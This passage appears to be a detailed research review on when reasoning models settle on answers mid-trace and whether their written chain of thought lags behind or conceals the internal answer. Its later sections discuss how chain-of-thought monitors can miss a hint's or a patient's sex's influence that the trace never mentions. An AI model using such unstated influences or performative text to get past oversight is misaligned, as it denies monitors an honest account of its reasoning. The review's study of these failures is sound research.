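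The jump came after 13 to 23 per cent of the tokens in Gemma 4 and after 43 to 68 per cent in GPT-OSS-20B. These figures exclude traces where the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and the average jump would probably come earlier if those were included. The included traces also had to show a substantial total rise in confidence, though not necessarily in one step.

The meaning of "confidence" is also not quite clear. The paper's main formula uses the probability of whichever answer is most likely at that step, while an appendix uses the first token of the final answer. With the main formula, the largest rise in confidence could be for a wrong guess that the model later drops. This is probably rare, since on MATH-500 nearly all of GPT-OSS-20B's guesses after the boundary match its final answer.

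Many traces contain a confident wrong answer before the boundary. On MATH-500, GPT-OSS-20B's traces averaged 688 tokens when they contained such an intermediate guess and 306 when they did not. The same guesses tended to recur when the model solved a problem again. For each pair of traces of the same problem, Scalena and colleagues divided the number of guesses found in both by the number found in at least one, and the median was 0.71.

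Scalena and colleagues interpret these guesses as hypotheses that the model considers and then revises. Recurrence fits that interpretation, but a subtotal that every solution has to compute would recur too. More than half of the stable wrong answers in Mo, Zhao and Geng's labelled sample were intermediate quantities, placeholders or guesses. Scalena and colleagues also report that the guesses recur at similar positions, with a median standard deviation of 0.5 per cent of the trace's length. But when they shuffled the positions among different problems, the figure rose only to 1.1 per cent, so much of this similarity is not specific to the problem.

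*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) likewise describes an abrupt shift from exploration to a "Confidence Region", where answers are accurate and stable. But GPT-OSS-20B seems to settle on an answer gradually in a navigation task. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had it navigate a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. The model reasoned before each move, and the researchers forced it to choose one of four directions at about 77 points in each of 1,276 traces.

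The preferred move stopped changing at a median of 49 per cent of the trace, after an average of six changes. The probability of the move the model eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace to 0.92 in the last quarter. The chance that the preferred move would differ at the next readout fell from 13.3 per cent in the first tenth to 1.9 per cent in the last.

These results conflict with the jumps less than they seem to. If every trace jumped from 0 to 1, but each at a different point, the average over all traces would still rise smoothly. Okcu and colleagues report averages, so individual traces could contain sharp jumps. Six changes of preference per decision are harder to reconcile with a single jump. But with only four options, the leading move can switch when two are nearly tied, even if the probabilities hardly change.

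A stable second half of the trace is also weaker evidence of a decision than it looks. If the preferred move had a constant 2 per cent chance of changing at each of 77 readouts, with no moment of decision, the stretch after the last change would still average 39 readouts, or half the trace. The fall from 13.3 to 1.9 per cent is better evidence that the preference settles, because a constant chance of changing could not produce it.

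### Last changes and brief flips

Datta and colleagues keep the traces in which the answer never changes, which are the majority on some tasks. The first four rows are for Qwen3-4B. The last three come from harder benchmarks that the researchers added later.

| Task | Never changes (%) | Changes per trace (smoothed) | Brief flips per trace | Tokens after last change | The same after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
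| Multiple choice | 58.6 | 3.59 (0.61) | 2.02 | 555 (35.7%) | 867 (43.1%) |
| Numerical answers | 19.4 | 7.15 (1.64) | 3.40 | 847 (42.6%) | 1,193 (51.8%) |
| Search queries | 53.5 | 0.85 (0.41) | 0.26 | 148 (64.7%) | 107 (44.7%) |
| Tool choice | 97.7 | 0.21 (0.02) | 0.14 | 647 (41.3%) | 856 (56.6%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 39.2 | 10.8 (1.3) | 6.5 | 1,186 (49.9%) | 1,765 (67.1%) |
| GPQA-Diamond | 35.5 | 10.9 (1.5) | 6.6 | 1,608 (45.7%) | 2,259 (59.8%) |
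| AIME 2026 | 27.2 | 14.3 (2.1) | 7.1 | 660 (16.4%) | 1,654 (32.9%) |

Stopping Qwen3-4B after about 1 per cent of its trace lowered its accuracy by 14.6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and by 60.3 on numerical ones. The drop is larger on numerical questions because, on most of them, the model doesn't have the correct answer until it has done some of the calculation.

In a brief flip, the model leaves an answer for at most three steps and then returns to it. Datta and colleagues treat flips as local instability, because they don't last long enough to affect the final answer. The text of the trace probably causes some of them. Zhou and colleagues found with false hints that a model that has to answer at once often repeats the latest candidate it has read. A sentence like "Could it be 15?" might therefore change the forced answer for a step without changing the answer the reasoning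 eventually reaches.

Whichever explanation is right, the flips greatly affect the measured location of the last change. A single flip near the end of a trace counts as the last change unless smoothing removes it. On AIME 2026, smoothing doubles the share of tokens after the last change, from 16.4 to 32.9 per cent. On search queries it lowers the share, probably because it removes every change from some traces, which then drop out of the average.

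That average evidently leaves out all traces in which the answer never changes. Counting them as settled from the start would raise the figure for tool choice from 41.3 to nearly 99 per cent, the unsmoothed multiple-choice figure from 36 to about 73 per cent, and the unsmoothed numerical figure from 43 to about 54 per cent. The paper's estimate that about half of the reasoning tokens come after the answer reaches its final value therefore applies only to traces in which reasoning changed the forced answer at least once.

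The summary figure, that answers change in only 32 per cent of queries, seems to be based on the smoothed trajectories. The average across the four tasks, weighted by sample size, is 31 per cent with smoothing and 37 per cent without.

The harder benchmarks don't show a simple delay. The model answered only 5.2 per cent of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam correctly, yet its forced answer never changed in 39 per cent of the traces, and half the tokens in the others came after the last change. A model that can't solve a question may have no reason to give up its first guess. On AIME 2026, where accuracy was 72.7 per cent, the answer settled much later. (That result may rest on very few problems, since 72.7 and 27.2 per cent are what 8 and 3 out of 11 would give.)

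### Available answers and stable answers

*Drop the Act* (2026) places the commitment point where a forced answer gives the correct result, and counts every step after it as performative. Like the first-match rule, this measures when an answer becomes available. The answer can still change after that, so it may not become stable until its last change, much later in the trace.

Dalton measured both on 77 additions of four- and six-digit numbers. Three successive training stages of Olmo 3 wrote traces for these problems, and each stage also gave forced answers from the other two stages' traces. Even in traces that ended with the correct sum, forced answers were often correct at the prompt and then unreliable until near the end.

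Dalton defines commitment as the first point from which every later forced answer is correct:

k* = min { k : the forced answer is correct at every j ≥ k }.

Halfway through, the answer was stable in 0 to 18.8 per cent of traces, depending on which stage wrote the trace and which stage read it. The range was 0 to 44.4 per cent at 80 per cent of the trace and 40.0 to 84.4 per cent at the end. So in many of these traces, nearly all of the text comes after the answer first becomes available and before it becomes stable. *Drop the Act* would call that text performative, while Dalton would count it as reasoning before commitment.

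Dalton's measure is also strict because it requires the correct answer and includes traces that ended with a wrong one. A trace that settles early on a wrong sum never counts as committed, which is why the final figures are well below 100 per cent. If the measure used the model's own final answer instead, more traces would count as committed halfway through.

The drop in the middle also doesn't show that the model lost the sum, since partial results in the text may only be pulling the forced answer away from it. Letting the model continue from those prefixes would show whether the final answer was ever in doubt. The experiment does show that a forced answer can be wrong even after several correct ones.

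### Wrong answers settle early too

*Concise-9B* compares right and wrong answers directly. It tests Qwen3.5-9B, with a limit of about 32,000 thinking tokens, on 1,276 hard problems and a broader set of 2,275. In half of all traces, the answer stopped changing within the first 36 per cent of the thinking.

| Outcome of the trace | Tokens after the answer settled, hard problems (%) | Tokens after the answer settled, broader set (%) |
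|---|---|---|
| Finished with the right answer | 65 | 67 |
| Finished with a wrong answer | 59 | 59 |
| Reached the token limit | 36 | 53 |
| All traces | 54 | 64 |

When the model finished with a wrong answer, it had settled on that answer almost as early as it settled on right ones, so an answer that has stayed the same for most of a trace is not much more likely to be right for that reason. On the hard problems, the median trace settled 35 per cent of the way through, but only 54 per cent of all tokens came after the answer had settled. The traces that reached the limit lower this share because they settled later and are also the longest.

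*When Does a Language Model Commit?* finds the same thing on a small scale. In eight traces from a task that asks whether one sum is larger than another, the model had settled on a wrong answer, by the paper's strict rule, before stating it.

Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, studied only wrong answers to multiple-choice questions about images. They scored the options before the reasoning, at one quarter, one half and three quarters of the trace, and at the end. They counted a wrong option as committed once it led at one of these points and at every later one. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accepts both text and images, the wrong option was committed by the midpoint in 33.8 per cent of errors, averaged over five sets of questions.

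"Committed" is a strong word for some of these leads. Pan and colleagues give an example in which the correct option has a probability of 0.285 before any reasoning and the wrong one has 0.268. After a quarter of the trace, the figures are 0.266 and 0.285, and the wrong option stays ahead until the end. The answer is hardly settled at that stage, because the lead is only two percentage points and other options hold 45 per cent of the probability. Pan and colleagues give no figure for correctly answered questions, so their result doesn't show whether wrong answers settle earlier than right ones.

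### Why the locations differ

| Study | Model and task | Rule | Readouts | Trace after the point (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalena and colleagues | Gemma 4, four benchmarks | Largest rise | Every sentence | 77 to 87 |
| Scalena and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B, four benchmarks | Largest rise | Every sentence | 32 to 57 |
| Datta and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B, numerical answers | Last change | Every sentence | 25 |
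| Datta and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | Last change | Every sentence | 36 |
| Okcu and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B, moves in a grid | Last change | About 77 per trace | 51 (median) |
| *Concise-9B* | Qwen3.5-9B, hard problems | All later readouts agree | Every 2,048 tokens | 54 |
| *Concise-9B* | Qwen3.5-9B, broader set | All later readouts agree | Every 2,048 tokens | 64 |
| *Stop When Reasoning Converges* | Five models | First match | Every step | 41 to 52 |

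The choice of rule explains some of the spread. Scalena and colleagues and Datta and colleagues both ran GPT-OSS-20B at medium reasoning effort, and more of the trace remained after the largest rise than after the last change, as in the invented trajectory. On any one trajectory, the first match can't come later than the last change, so the first-match rule should leave at least as much of the trace remaining. But it leaves less in *Stop When Reasoning Converges* than the last-change rule does in *Concise-9B*, so differences between models and problems must matter at least as much as the choice of rule.

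Each study also averages over a different set of traces. Scalena and colleagues exclude questions the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and Datta and colleagues leave unchanged traces out of their token averages. The other two studies with a stability rule have no such filter. *Concise-9B* includes answers that were in place from the start, which raises its figures relative to those of the first two studies.

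Wide spacing between readouts can make an answer seem to settle later or earlier than it did. *Concise-9B* describes its wide spacing as conservative, because an answer may settle up to 2,048 tokens before the readout that first shows it. Traces with fewer than 3,072 thinking tokens have no readout and count as settling at the end. But widely spaced readouts also miss brief flips. In the invented trajectory, the readouts after steps 6 and 9 both gave 12, so they missed the change to 15 between them, and the answer seemed to settle two steps too early. The flips that Datta and colleagues found suggest this could happen often, at least under a rule that counts every change.

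Scalena and colleagues conclude that the point where the answer stops changing depends more on the model family than on the task. The gap between Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS-20B is large enough to make this plausible, although the study's filter leaves a different set of problems for each model. This point, expressed as a percentage of the trace, also depends on how much the model writes after its answer stops changing. When Datta and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from medium to high, the share of tokens after the last change on numerical questions rose from 25 to 40 per cent, and the number of these tokens rose from 307 to 824.

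The reverse happens in *Concise-9B*, where a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained to write less settles on its answer a median of 56 per cent of the way through its trace, instead of 36. It writes only 12 per cent fewer tokens before that point, so most of the apparent delay comes from writing less afterwards. Comparing token counts before the commitment point would avoid this problem, at least for models with similar tokenizers.

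Difficulty has a less consistent effect. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, measured the proportion of the trace a model needs before its forced answer stops changing. The most common value was close to 0 for factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, about 0.8 for school and competition mathematics, and close to 0.9 for GPQA and AIME 2024. In *Concise-9B*, by contrast, the median location was almost the same for the hard problems and the broader set. A harder problem can require both more steps to solve and more checking afterwards, so the answer may settle after more tokens but at a similar fraction of the trace. When the model can't solve a problem, as on most of Humanity's Last Exam, it may keep the same wrong guess throughout the trace.

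All these locations can be identified only once the trace is complete, because a larger rise in confidence or another change of answer may still come. Smoothing doesn't need future steps, but it can't rule out a later change that lasts. *Concise-9B* reports that early readouts often agree on an answer that the model later revises.

An answer may still change after the saved trace ends. On the hard problems, 213 of Qwen3.5-9B's traces reached the token limit, and the study treated the answer forced at that point as final. When the model continued those traces to as many as 80,000 tokens, the number of correct answers rose by 32, so at least 32 answers changed after the original measurement ended.

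## Does the written reasoning lag behind the model's internal answer?

To find out whether the written reasoning lags, researchers need to compare the model's internal answer at a given point with the answer a reader could infer from the text up to that point. If a model settles on an answer early and the trace states it at once, there is no lag.

### Three readings of each prefix

Boppana and colleagues made this comparison for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At the same points in each trace, they recorded an attention probe's prediction, the model's forced answer and a text monitor's prediction, then checked how often each matched the model's final answer. The monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, could reply "N/A" if the text did not yet indicate an option.

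On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor was much less accurate at first and then caught up. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved at similar rates.

To quantify the difference, they calculated a "performativity rate". They fitted a quadratic curve to each method's accuracy, took the slopes at intervals of 5 per cent of the trace, and averaged the difference:

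performativity rate = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|.

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 85 to 97 per cent over a trace and the monitor's from 40 to 95 per cent. If the trace has length 1, the average slopes are 0.12 and 0.55, and the rate is the difference between them, 0.43. A rate near zero means both improve at about the same pace over the trace.

| Model | Questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
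|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A curve's average slope depends only on where it starts and ends. So if the monitor's curve is steeper than the probe's throughout, the rate is the probe's lead at the beginning minus its lead at the end. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, the monitor gained about 42 percentage points on the probe. The rate doesn't measure how long that took. It would also be zero for a monitor that stayed 30 points behind from start to finish.

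The rates on the two benchmarks differ by a factor of 35 for DeepSeek-R1 but only by a factor of two for GPT-OSS. Boppana and colleagues describe reasoning on GPQA-Diamond as genuine, a description that fits DeepSeek-R1 better than GPT-OSS.

Two of DeepSeek-R1's traces, both from MMLU-Redux, illustrate the difference. One question is about the meaning of the term "New World Order". Immediately after the prompt, the probe gave option B a probability of more than 90 per cent. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's output stayed the same. The other question is about the output of a print command in Python 3. The probe initially gave the highest probability to B, which follows the rules of Python 2, and that probability reached 90 per cent after the model had reviewed the options. At step 38 the model wrote about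 a difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to C.

The Python trace, their example of genuine reasoning, also shows that the model can abandon an option after the probe has given it a probability of 90 per cent. The same reading in the history trace therefore suggests performative reasoning only once we know the model's final answer.

Boppana and colleagues repeated the comparison on MMLU-Redux with four smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The probe predicted the answer better at the start in larger models, although results were similar for the 7, 14 and 32-billion-parameter versions. In the 1.5-billion version, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved mainly in the second half of the reasoning. The probe's early lead over the monitor was smaller in the smaller models, which they attribute to the questions being harder for those models.

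That is plausible, but the probes for the smaller models were also less accurate overall, and a less accurate probe has a smaller lead whatever the model is doing. The full DeepSeek-R1 differs from the distilled models in both training and size. Its initial gap was larger, but the monitor closed it faster, so the larger gap came with a shorter lag.

### Would a better reader have closed the gap?

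The size of the gap between the probe and the monitor depends on the monitor's instructions. The monitor was told not to solve the question, to treat discussion of the options as neutral, and to answer "N/A" rather than guess too early. The probe always outputs a letter, and random guesses are right a quarter of the time. "N/A" presumably counts as a miss, so a probe that had found nothing would still score 25 points higher than a monitor that always answered "N/A".

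Abstention can't explain the whole result, because the same monitor did about as well as the probe on DeepSeek-R1's GPQA-Diamond traces. But the monitor was also told not to solve the question, and that restriction matters more when questions are easy. A reader who knows what a historical term means can often predict DeepSeek-R1's answer without reading the trace, because the model usually gets such questions right. The probes also beat chance while the model was still reading the question. Part of the gap on MMLU-Redux may therefore come from barring the monitor from using knowledge that would have let it predict the answer.

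It would be useful to compare the probe with a second monitor that is allowed to answer the question itself. The probe would probably still have an advantage, because in the MMLU experiment by Han and colleagues, the same type of probe predicted most of the model's wrong answers. A monitor that relied on knowing the correct answer would have missed them.

The prompt also asked for step-by-step analysis before the answer, so even a model that could answer from memory would have to write something first to follow the instructions. The mismatch between text and internal preference in such a trace is real, but it may exist only because the model followed the requested format.

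### Backtracking and "aha" moments

Reasoning traces often contain remarks such as "Wait" or "I see now". If these were only a learned style, we might expect them just as often when the model already strongly favours one answer. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini label the steps in which the model backtracks, has a new realisation or reconsiders earlier reasoning. They separated out the traces in which the probe gave its final answer a probability of at least 90 per cent throughout. There were 215 of these among DeepSeek-R1's 522 traces on MMLU-Redux and 124 among GPT-OSS's 514.

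| Events per step | DeepSeek-R1, confident throughout | DeepSeek-R1, other traces | GPT-OSS, confident throughout | GPT-OSS, other traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.068 |
| Realisation | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| All | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.053 | 0.096 |

These events were about half as frequent in the confident traces. Boppana and colleagues conclude that the events reflect genuine uncertainty, and they make a stronger claim in their abstract, that the events occur "almost exclusively" in traces where the probe shows large shifts. The table doesn't support that wording, since even DeepSeek-R1's confident traces contain one event every 50 steps. Question difficulty alone could also explain the association, if hard questions both lower the probe's confidence and lead the model to write more reconsiderations.

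Boppana and colleagues tested whether the model tends to state a reconsideration within ten steps of a shift in the probe, defined as a change of at least 20 percentage points in the probability of its leading answer between two steps. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift as in ten-step windows without one, but this pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations followed 59 per cent of shifts and appeared in 35 per cent of windows without one, but on GPQA-Diamond they were less common after a shift. Other window lengths and thresholds changed the results substantially, so there is no consistent order in which the text and the probe change.

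One possible reason is that a model can doubt an answer without favouring another. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied "answer proposals", sentences in which the model arrives at an answer and could plausibly stop. They used three models with 32 billion parameters and five benchmarks. Between 84 and 89 per cent of traces contained proposals of only one distinct answer, but these traces averaged 4.7 to 8.6 proposals each, depending on the model. At least half of the proposals before the last one were immediately followed by a word such as "Wait" or "But". Most of this backtracking therefore returned to the same answer.

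Cheng and colleagues measured confidence by adding a sentence after each proposal that asked the model to rate its answer from 0 to 9. The difference in mean activations between high and low ratings gave them a confidence direction. Adding this direction at the end of a proposal lowered the probability of a backtracking word by 22 to 34 percentage points, and subtracting it raised the probability by 36 to 42 points.

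The researchers obtained another direction by comparing final proposals with earlier ones. It changed backtracking about as much as the confidence direction did, but it hardly affected the confidence ratings. Switching between adding and subtracting it moved the average rating by 0.6 to 1.2 points, compared with 4.3 to 6.1 for the confidence direction. So the confidence direction isn't simply a signal to stop writing. When the researchers kept steering after a mid-trace proposal, they could shorten the remaining text by about 1,300 tokens or lengthen it by about 2,500, with little change in accuracy.

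This shows that changing a model's confidence can change how often it backtracks. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show how much models rely on this direction in normal use. Without steering, the activations' position along the direction correlated with whether the model stopped in Olmo 3 (0.49) and Qwen3 (0.64), but not at all in a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Models also sometimes stop without expressing confidence, writing only that they have already spent a long time on the problem.

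More substantial changes of approach may be rare, at least in small models. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) used GPT-4o to look for changes of strategy in over a million traces from Qwen2.5 and Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters. About 6.3 per cent of traces contained one, and these were usually less accurate than the others. D'Aliberti and Ribeiro interpret the changes as symptoms of unstable reasoning. But a model is more likely to change strategy when its first attempt is failing, so lower accuracy alone doesn't show that the change did harm.

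Prompting the models to reconsider answers produced with high entropy raised accuracy on competition mathematics by 8.4 percentage points. Some of that gain may come simply from having a second attempt. *AhaPro* (2026) argues that final accuracy is an incomplete measure, because a model can find a better line of reasoning and then fail to keep it.

### Comparing the logit lens with the text

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, measured the lag without training a probe. They tested nine open models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters on seven benchmarks. At the end of each step, the logit lens gave a probability for the first-choice target of their study, the correct answer's token, and they counted the model as committed if this was above 0.3. A program checked whether the correct answer had appeared anywhere in the trace so far. Their measure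 is

agreement = steps where both readings are "yes" or both are "no" / all steps.

The average agreement was 61.9 per cent. Li and colleagues conclude that a trace doesn't reliably show when the answer formed, but the figure is hard to interpret because they don't report how much agreement to expect by chance. In a ten-step trace that first states the answer in step 8, the readings would agree on six steps if the lens detected the answer from step 4 onwards, but on seven if the lens never detected it.

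When the text and the lens disagree, the text can also be ahead. On MMLU-Pro, the answer tended to appear in the text before the lens detected it, though for a multiple-choice question, discussing the correct option might be enough to trigger the text check. The other 38 per cent of steps therefore don't show that models had secretly settled on an answer.

Another problem is that both readings track the correct answer instead of the model's own. Suppose C is correct, but the model favours B from the first step, reasons for two pages and then answers B. If the text never mentions C, both readings stay at "no" and the trace scores 100 per cent, even though the text lagged behind the model's preference throughout.

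*When Does a Language Model Commit?* avoids this by tracking the answer the model eventually gives. Zhang and colleagues measured how many tokens passed between the point where Qwen3-4B's preference for "yes" or "no" stabilised and the point where a program could read the answer from the text. This lead averaged 17 to 20 tokens when the model had to say whether a sum was even, and the preference stabilised about 60 per cent of the way to the stated answer. When the model compared two sums, the lead was 31 tokens out of 37. For the eight wrong answers that had stabilised early, the lead averaged 19 tokens. This is cleaner evidence of a lag, but the main tasks required the answer on the last of five lines, so the format guaranteed some delay.

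### Five types of mismatch

Li and colleagues sorted 168,302 mismatches into five types, which can overlap.

| Type | What the detector looks for | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulated step | The two readings disagree, and the lens probability changes by less than 0.02 | 58.0 |
| Hidden reasoning | The lens probability changes sharply, but the text's answer status does not | 19.9 |
| Contradictory state | The two readings disagree while the lens is highly confident | 15.5 |
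| Silent error correction | A run of disagreement ends without an explicit correction in the text | 5.2 |
| Premature convergence | The lens detects the answer at least two steps before the text states it | 1.4 |

Li and colleagues use "confabulated" for text that continues after the model has settled on an answer, whether or not the text is true. They present this as the dominant pattern, but their detector doesn't require the model to have settled. It also counts a step as confabulated if the text mentions the correct answer while the lens probability stays near zero. About 85 per cent of confabulated steps came from traces without premature convergence, and on MMLU-Pro the figure was 99 per cent.

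They did examine 1,704 confabulated steps in more detail. The lens probability averaged 0.85, which supports their interpretation for these steps, but the steps are less than 2 per cent of the total. The committed answer never changed, but this adds little evidence because the detector selects steps where the probability barely moves. Their experiments on cutting or replacing such text test whether it still affects the answer, which is a separate question.

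The nine models include three pairs, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Each pair has a Qwen2.5 model and a model of the same architecture distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Compared with the Qwen2.5 model, the distilled model's average agreement was 0.5 percentage points lower at 7 billion parameters, 5.6 points higher at 14 billion and 10.6 points lower at 32 billion. Without MMLU-Pro, the difference at 32 billion shrinks to 1.2 points, so distillation had no clear effect on overall agreement.

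The types of mismatch changed more. At 32 billion parameters, confabulated steps made up 57.6 per cent of mismatches in the Qwen2.5 model and 37.4 per cent in the distilled one, while contradictory states rose from 7.1 to 28.9 per cent. Li and colleagues suggest that a monitor designed to detect padding could miss these contradictions. But a step can apparently count as contradictory simply because the lens reads out an answer with high confidence before the text reaches it. Severity scores for contradictory states and premature convergence correlated at 0.94, so the two detectors may largely be measuring the same thing.

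### Removing the answer's direction

To test whether the signal affects what the model writes, Li and colleagues altered its activations. They took the answer token's direction from the output matrix, scaled it to length 1, and calculated

h′ = h − α(h · d)d,

where d is that direction. With α = 1, this removes the activation's component along d. They tried strengths of 1, 3, 5 and 10 at four layers and reported the strength that changed the answer's probability most. They then counted how often the final answer switched between right and wrong.

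The effect was largest for the 32-billion-parameter distilled model on ProsQA, a set of planning puzzles, where 55 per cent of answers switched. The 7-billion-parameter distilled model reached 38 per cent on the same puzzles. On GPQA-Diamond, no model exceeded 10 per cent.

The 55 per cent is 11 of 20 traces. Strengths above 1 reverse the component rather than just removing it, and at α = 10 the reversed component is nine times as large as the original. Some outputs broke down into repeated fragments of the answer, such as pieces of the invented word "impus". If the intervention stops the model from writing a word, it will change the final answer whether or not the model had decided earlier. Li and colleagues report no comparison with random directions, which Cox and colleagues used in their steering experiments. The result is therefore better evidence that the model needs the direction to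 write the answer than that the lens had detected a decision.

### Difficulty, benchmark or model family?

Boppana and colleagues explain the lag by difficulty relative to the model, whereas Li and colleagues conclude that the choice of benchmark matters most. Their test for differences among the four main models found no significant effect (p = 0.45). The scores from all nine models give these averages:

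| Benchmark | Average agreement (%) | Range across models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 78 | 70 to 81 |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects | 75 | 51 to 90 |
| Logical Deduction | 72 | 49 to 87 |
| PrOntoQA (symbolic logic) | 68 | 50 to 91 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 61 | 53 to 74 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam knowledge) | 52 | 13 to 92 |
| ProsQA (planning) | 27 | 4 to 37 |

The high agreement on GPQA-Diamond fits the difficulty explanation, but the ProsQA result doesn't. The five models tested scored near zero on ProsQA without a trace and above 94 per cent with a trace. If a trace keeps pace with the answer whenever the model needs to reason, agreement should have been high on ProsQA too. The logit lens is particularly prone to detecting the next word, though, so the ProsQA result could reflect a measurement flaw rather than an exception to the difficulty explanation.

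On MMLU-Pro, four models scored about 90 per cent and the other five scored 25 per cent or less. Neither size nor family explains the split, since the Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters are in the high group and the one with 14 billion is in the low group. Differences in how the models format their answers might explain it, because they would affect both the lens and the text check. With this much variation between models on a single benchmark, the lack of a significant overall effect is weak evidence that the model doesn't matter.

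Jia and Mu inserted errors into reasoning traces and attribute 98.8 per cent of the explained variation in their results to task difficulty and 0.8 per cent to the type of error. They did not include model family in this comparison. Across 29 MMLU subjects, the inserted error led to a wrong answer in 7.5 per cent of cases for high-school psychology and 53.7 per cent for global facts. Questions about global facts mostly test recall, so a model may follow the error because it doesn't remember the fact, even if the trace contains little real computation. The difference between easy and hard tasks was smaller in a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, which suggests that training also matters.

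*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) reports a result on model size that at first seems to contradict Boppana and colleagues. Models tracked four letters through a series of swaps between boxes, writing down the arrangement after each swap. Xin replaced one arrangement with a wrong one and checked whether the model continued from it. The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, continued from the wrong arrangement 16 to 18 per cent of the time, and the 14-billion-parameter models 97 to 100 per cent. Across 25 models, this rate had a correlation of 0.99 with tracking accuracy. For models with at least 4 billion parameters, further training after the base stage made almost no difference.

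The two findings are compatible because none of Xin's models could handle four or more swaps without writing them down. For two swaps, accuracy without a written trace rose from 9 per cent in the smallest post-trained Qwen3 model to 58 per cent in the largest. A larger model can therefore skip the written work on more tasks, but it follows that work more reliably when it needs it.

Model family may matter more than size for whether a trace mentions what influenced the answer. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Xin evaluates a wide range of open reasoning models and reports that training method and model family were better predictors than size of whether a model acknowledged hints. A model that acknowledges hints can still state its answer late, so this result doesn't settle which factor has the greatest effect on the lag.

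### What the lag means for someone reading a trace

The lag matters more for a monitor that has to intervene before the trace ends, for instance to stop an AI agent from taking a harmful action, than for someone who can read the whole trace. The model may already strongly favour the action before the text shows this. A probe could give an earlier warning, but the Python example shows that the model's answer may later change, so acting on every early reading would cause false alarms.

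A complete trace can also be misleading about when the model became sure of its answer. The model may spend several paragraphs weighing options that were never close, and after "Wait" it often checks the same answer again. Boppana and colleagues point out that training mainly rewards correct answers, so it does little to encourage models to state a preference early.

Li and colleagues warn that traces may be least informative about timing where they improve accuracy most. Across 35 combinations of model and benchmark, agreement correlated at −0.42 with the accuracy gained from reasoning. Without ProsQA, the correlation was +0.09, so the negative correlation is not a good reason to distrust useful traces in general.

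For safety monitoring, whether the trace shows why the model chose its answer usually matters more than whether the trace lags behind that answer. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) distinguishes traces that justify an existing answer from traces that carry out the necessary computation. Across eleven models, it replicates the finding that a monitor can detect the use of a hint when the model has to work through that hint in writing. The model doesn't have to work through a simple hint in writing, so it can use one without mentioning it.

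The same can happen even when the task as a whole requires reasoning. In a difficult diagnosis task in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), the patient's sex strongly affected the models' answers, but the traces almost never mentioned its influence. The models needed the trace to reach a diagnosis, but presumably not to take the patient's sex into account. Comparing a probe with a monitor might show no lag in such a trace, but it would not reveal this influence.

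## Do the steps after the answer stops changing matter?

By definition, the forced answer stays the same after its last change, so its stability doesn't show whether the later steps were useful. In the invented counting trace, the forced answer settles on 12 at step 8. Suppose the model then checks 12 against the original problem in step 9 and confirms it. Step 9 looks redundant because the answer didn't change, but if the model had miscounted, the same check might have led it to another answer, and the commitment point would have come later. The steps after the commitment point can therefore include checks that confirm the final answer, but never checks that lead to a correction.

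Researchers can avoid this problem in two ways. They can alter the text and see whether the answer changes, or they can stop traces early, using a rule based only on what the model has written so far, and count how many answers get worse.

### Altering the text

Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces on AIME 2025 problems, shifting a fixed percentage of them, chosen at random, by 1 to 5 each. In one condition, they altered only numbers after the commitment boundary (the sentence with the largest rise in confidence) and kept the whole trace. In the other, they altered numbers up to the boundary and deleted everything after it. They then forced the model to answer and compared its answer with the original.

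| Numbers altered (%) | Answer survives, earlier numbers altered and later text deleted (%) | Answer survives, later numbers altered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 61 | 95 |
| 50 | 27 | 72 |

Scalena and colleagues conclude that the text after the boundary has little to no effect on the answer, but their comparison probably exaggerates the difference between altering earlier and later numbers. The model still had the complete original working when they altered the later numbers, but when they altered the earlier ones, they also removed any later passage that repeated the correct figures or redid the calculation. Keeping the later text in both conditions would show how much of the 34-point gap at 20 per cent comes from where the errors are.

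The later text also had some effect. Altering half of its numbers changed 28 per cent of the answers, even though the original working was intact. Some of the altered numbers were probably the answer itself, and a model that has to answer at once tends to copy the latest candidate answer it has read.

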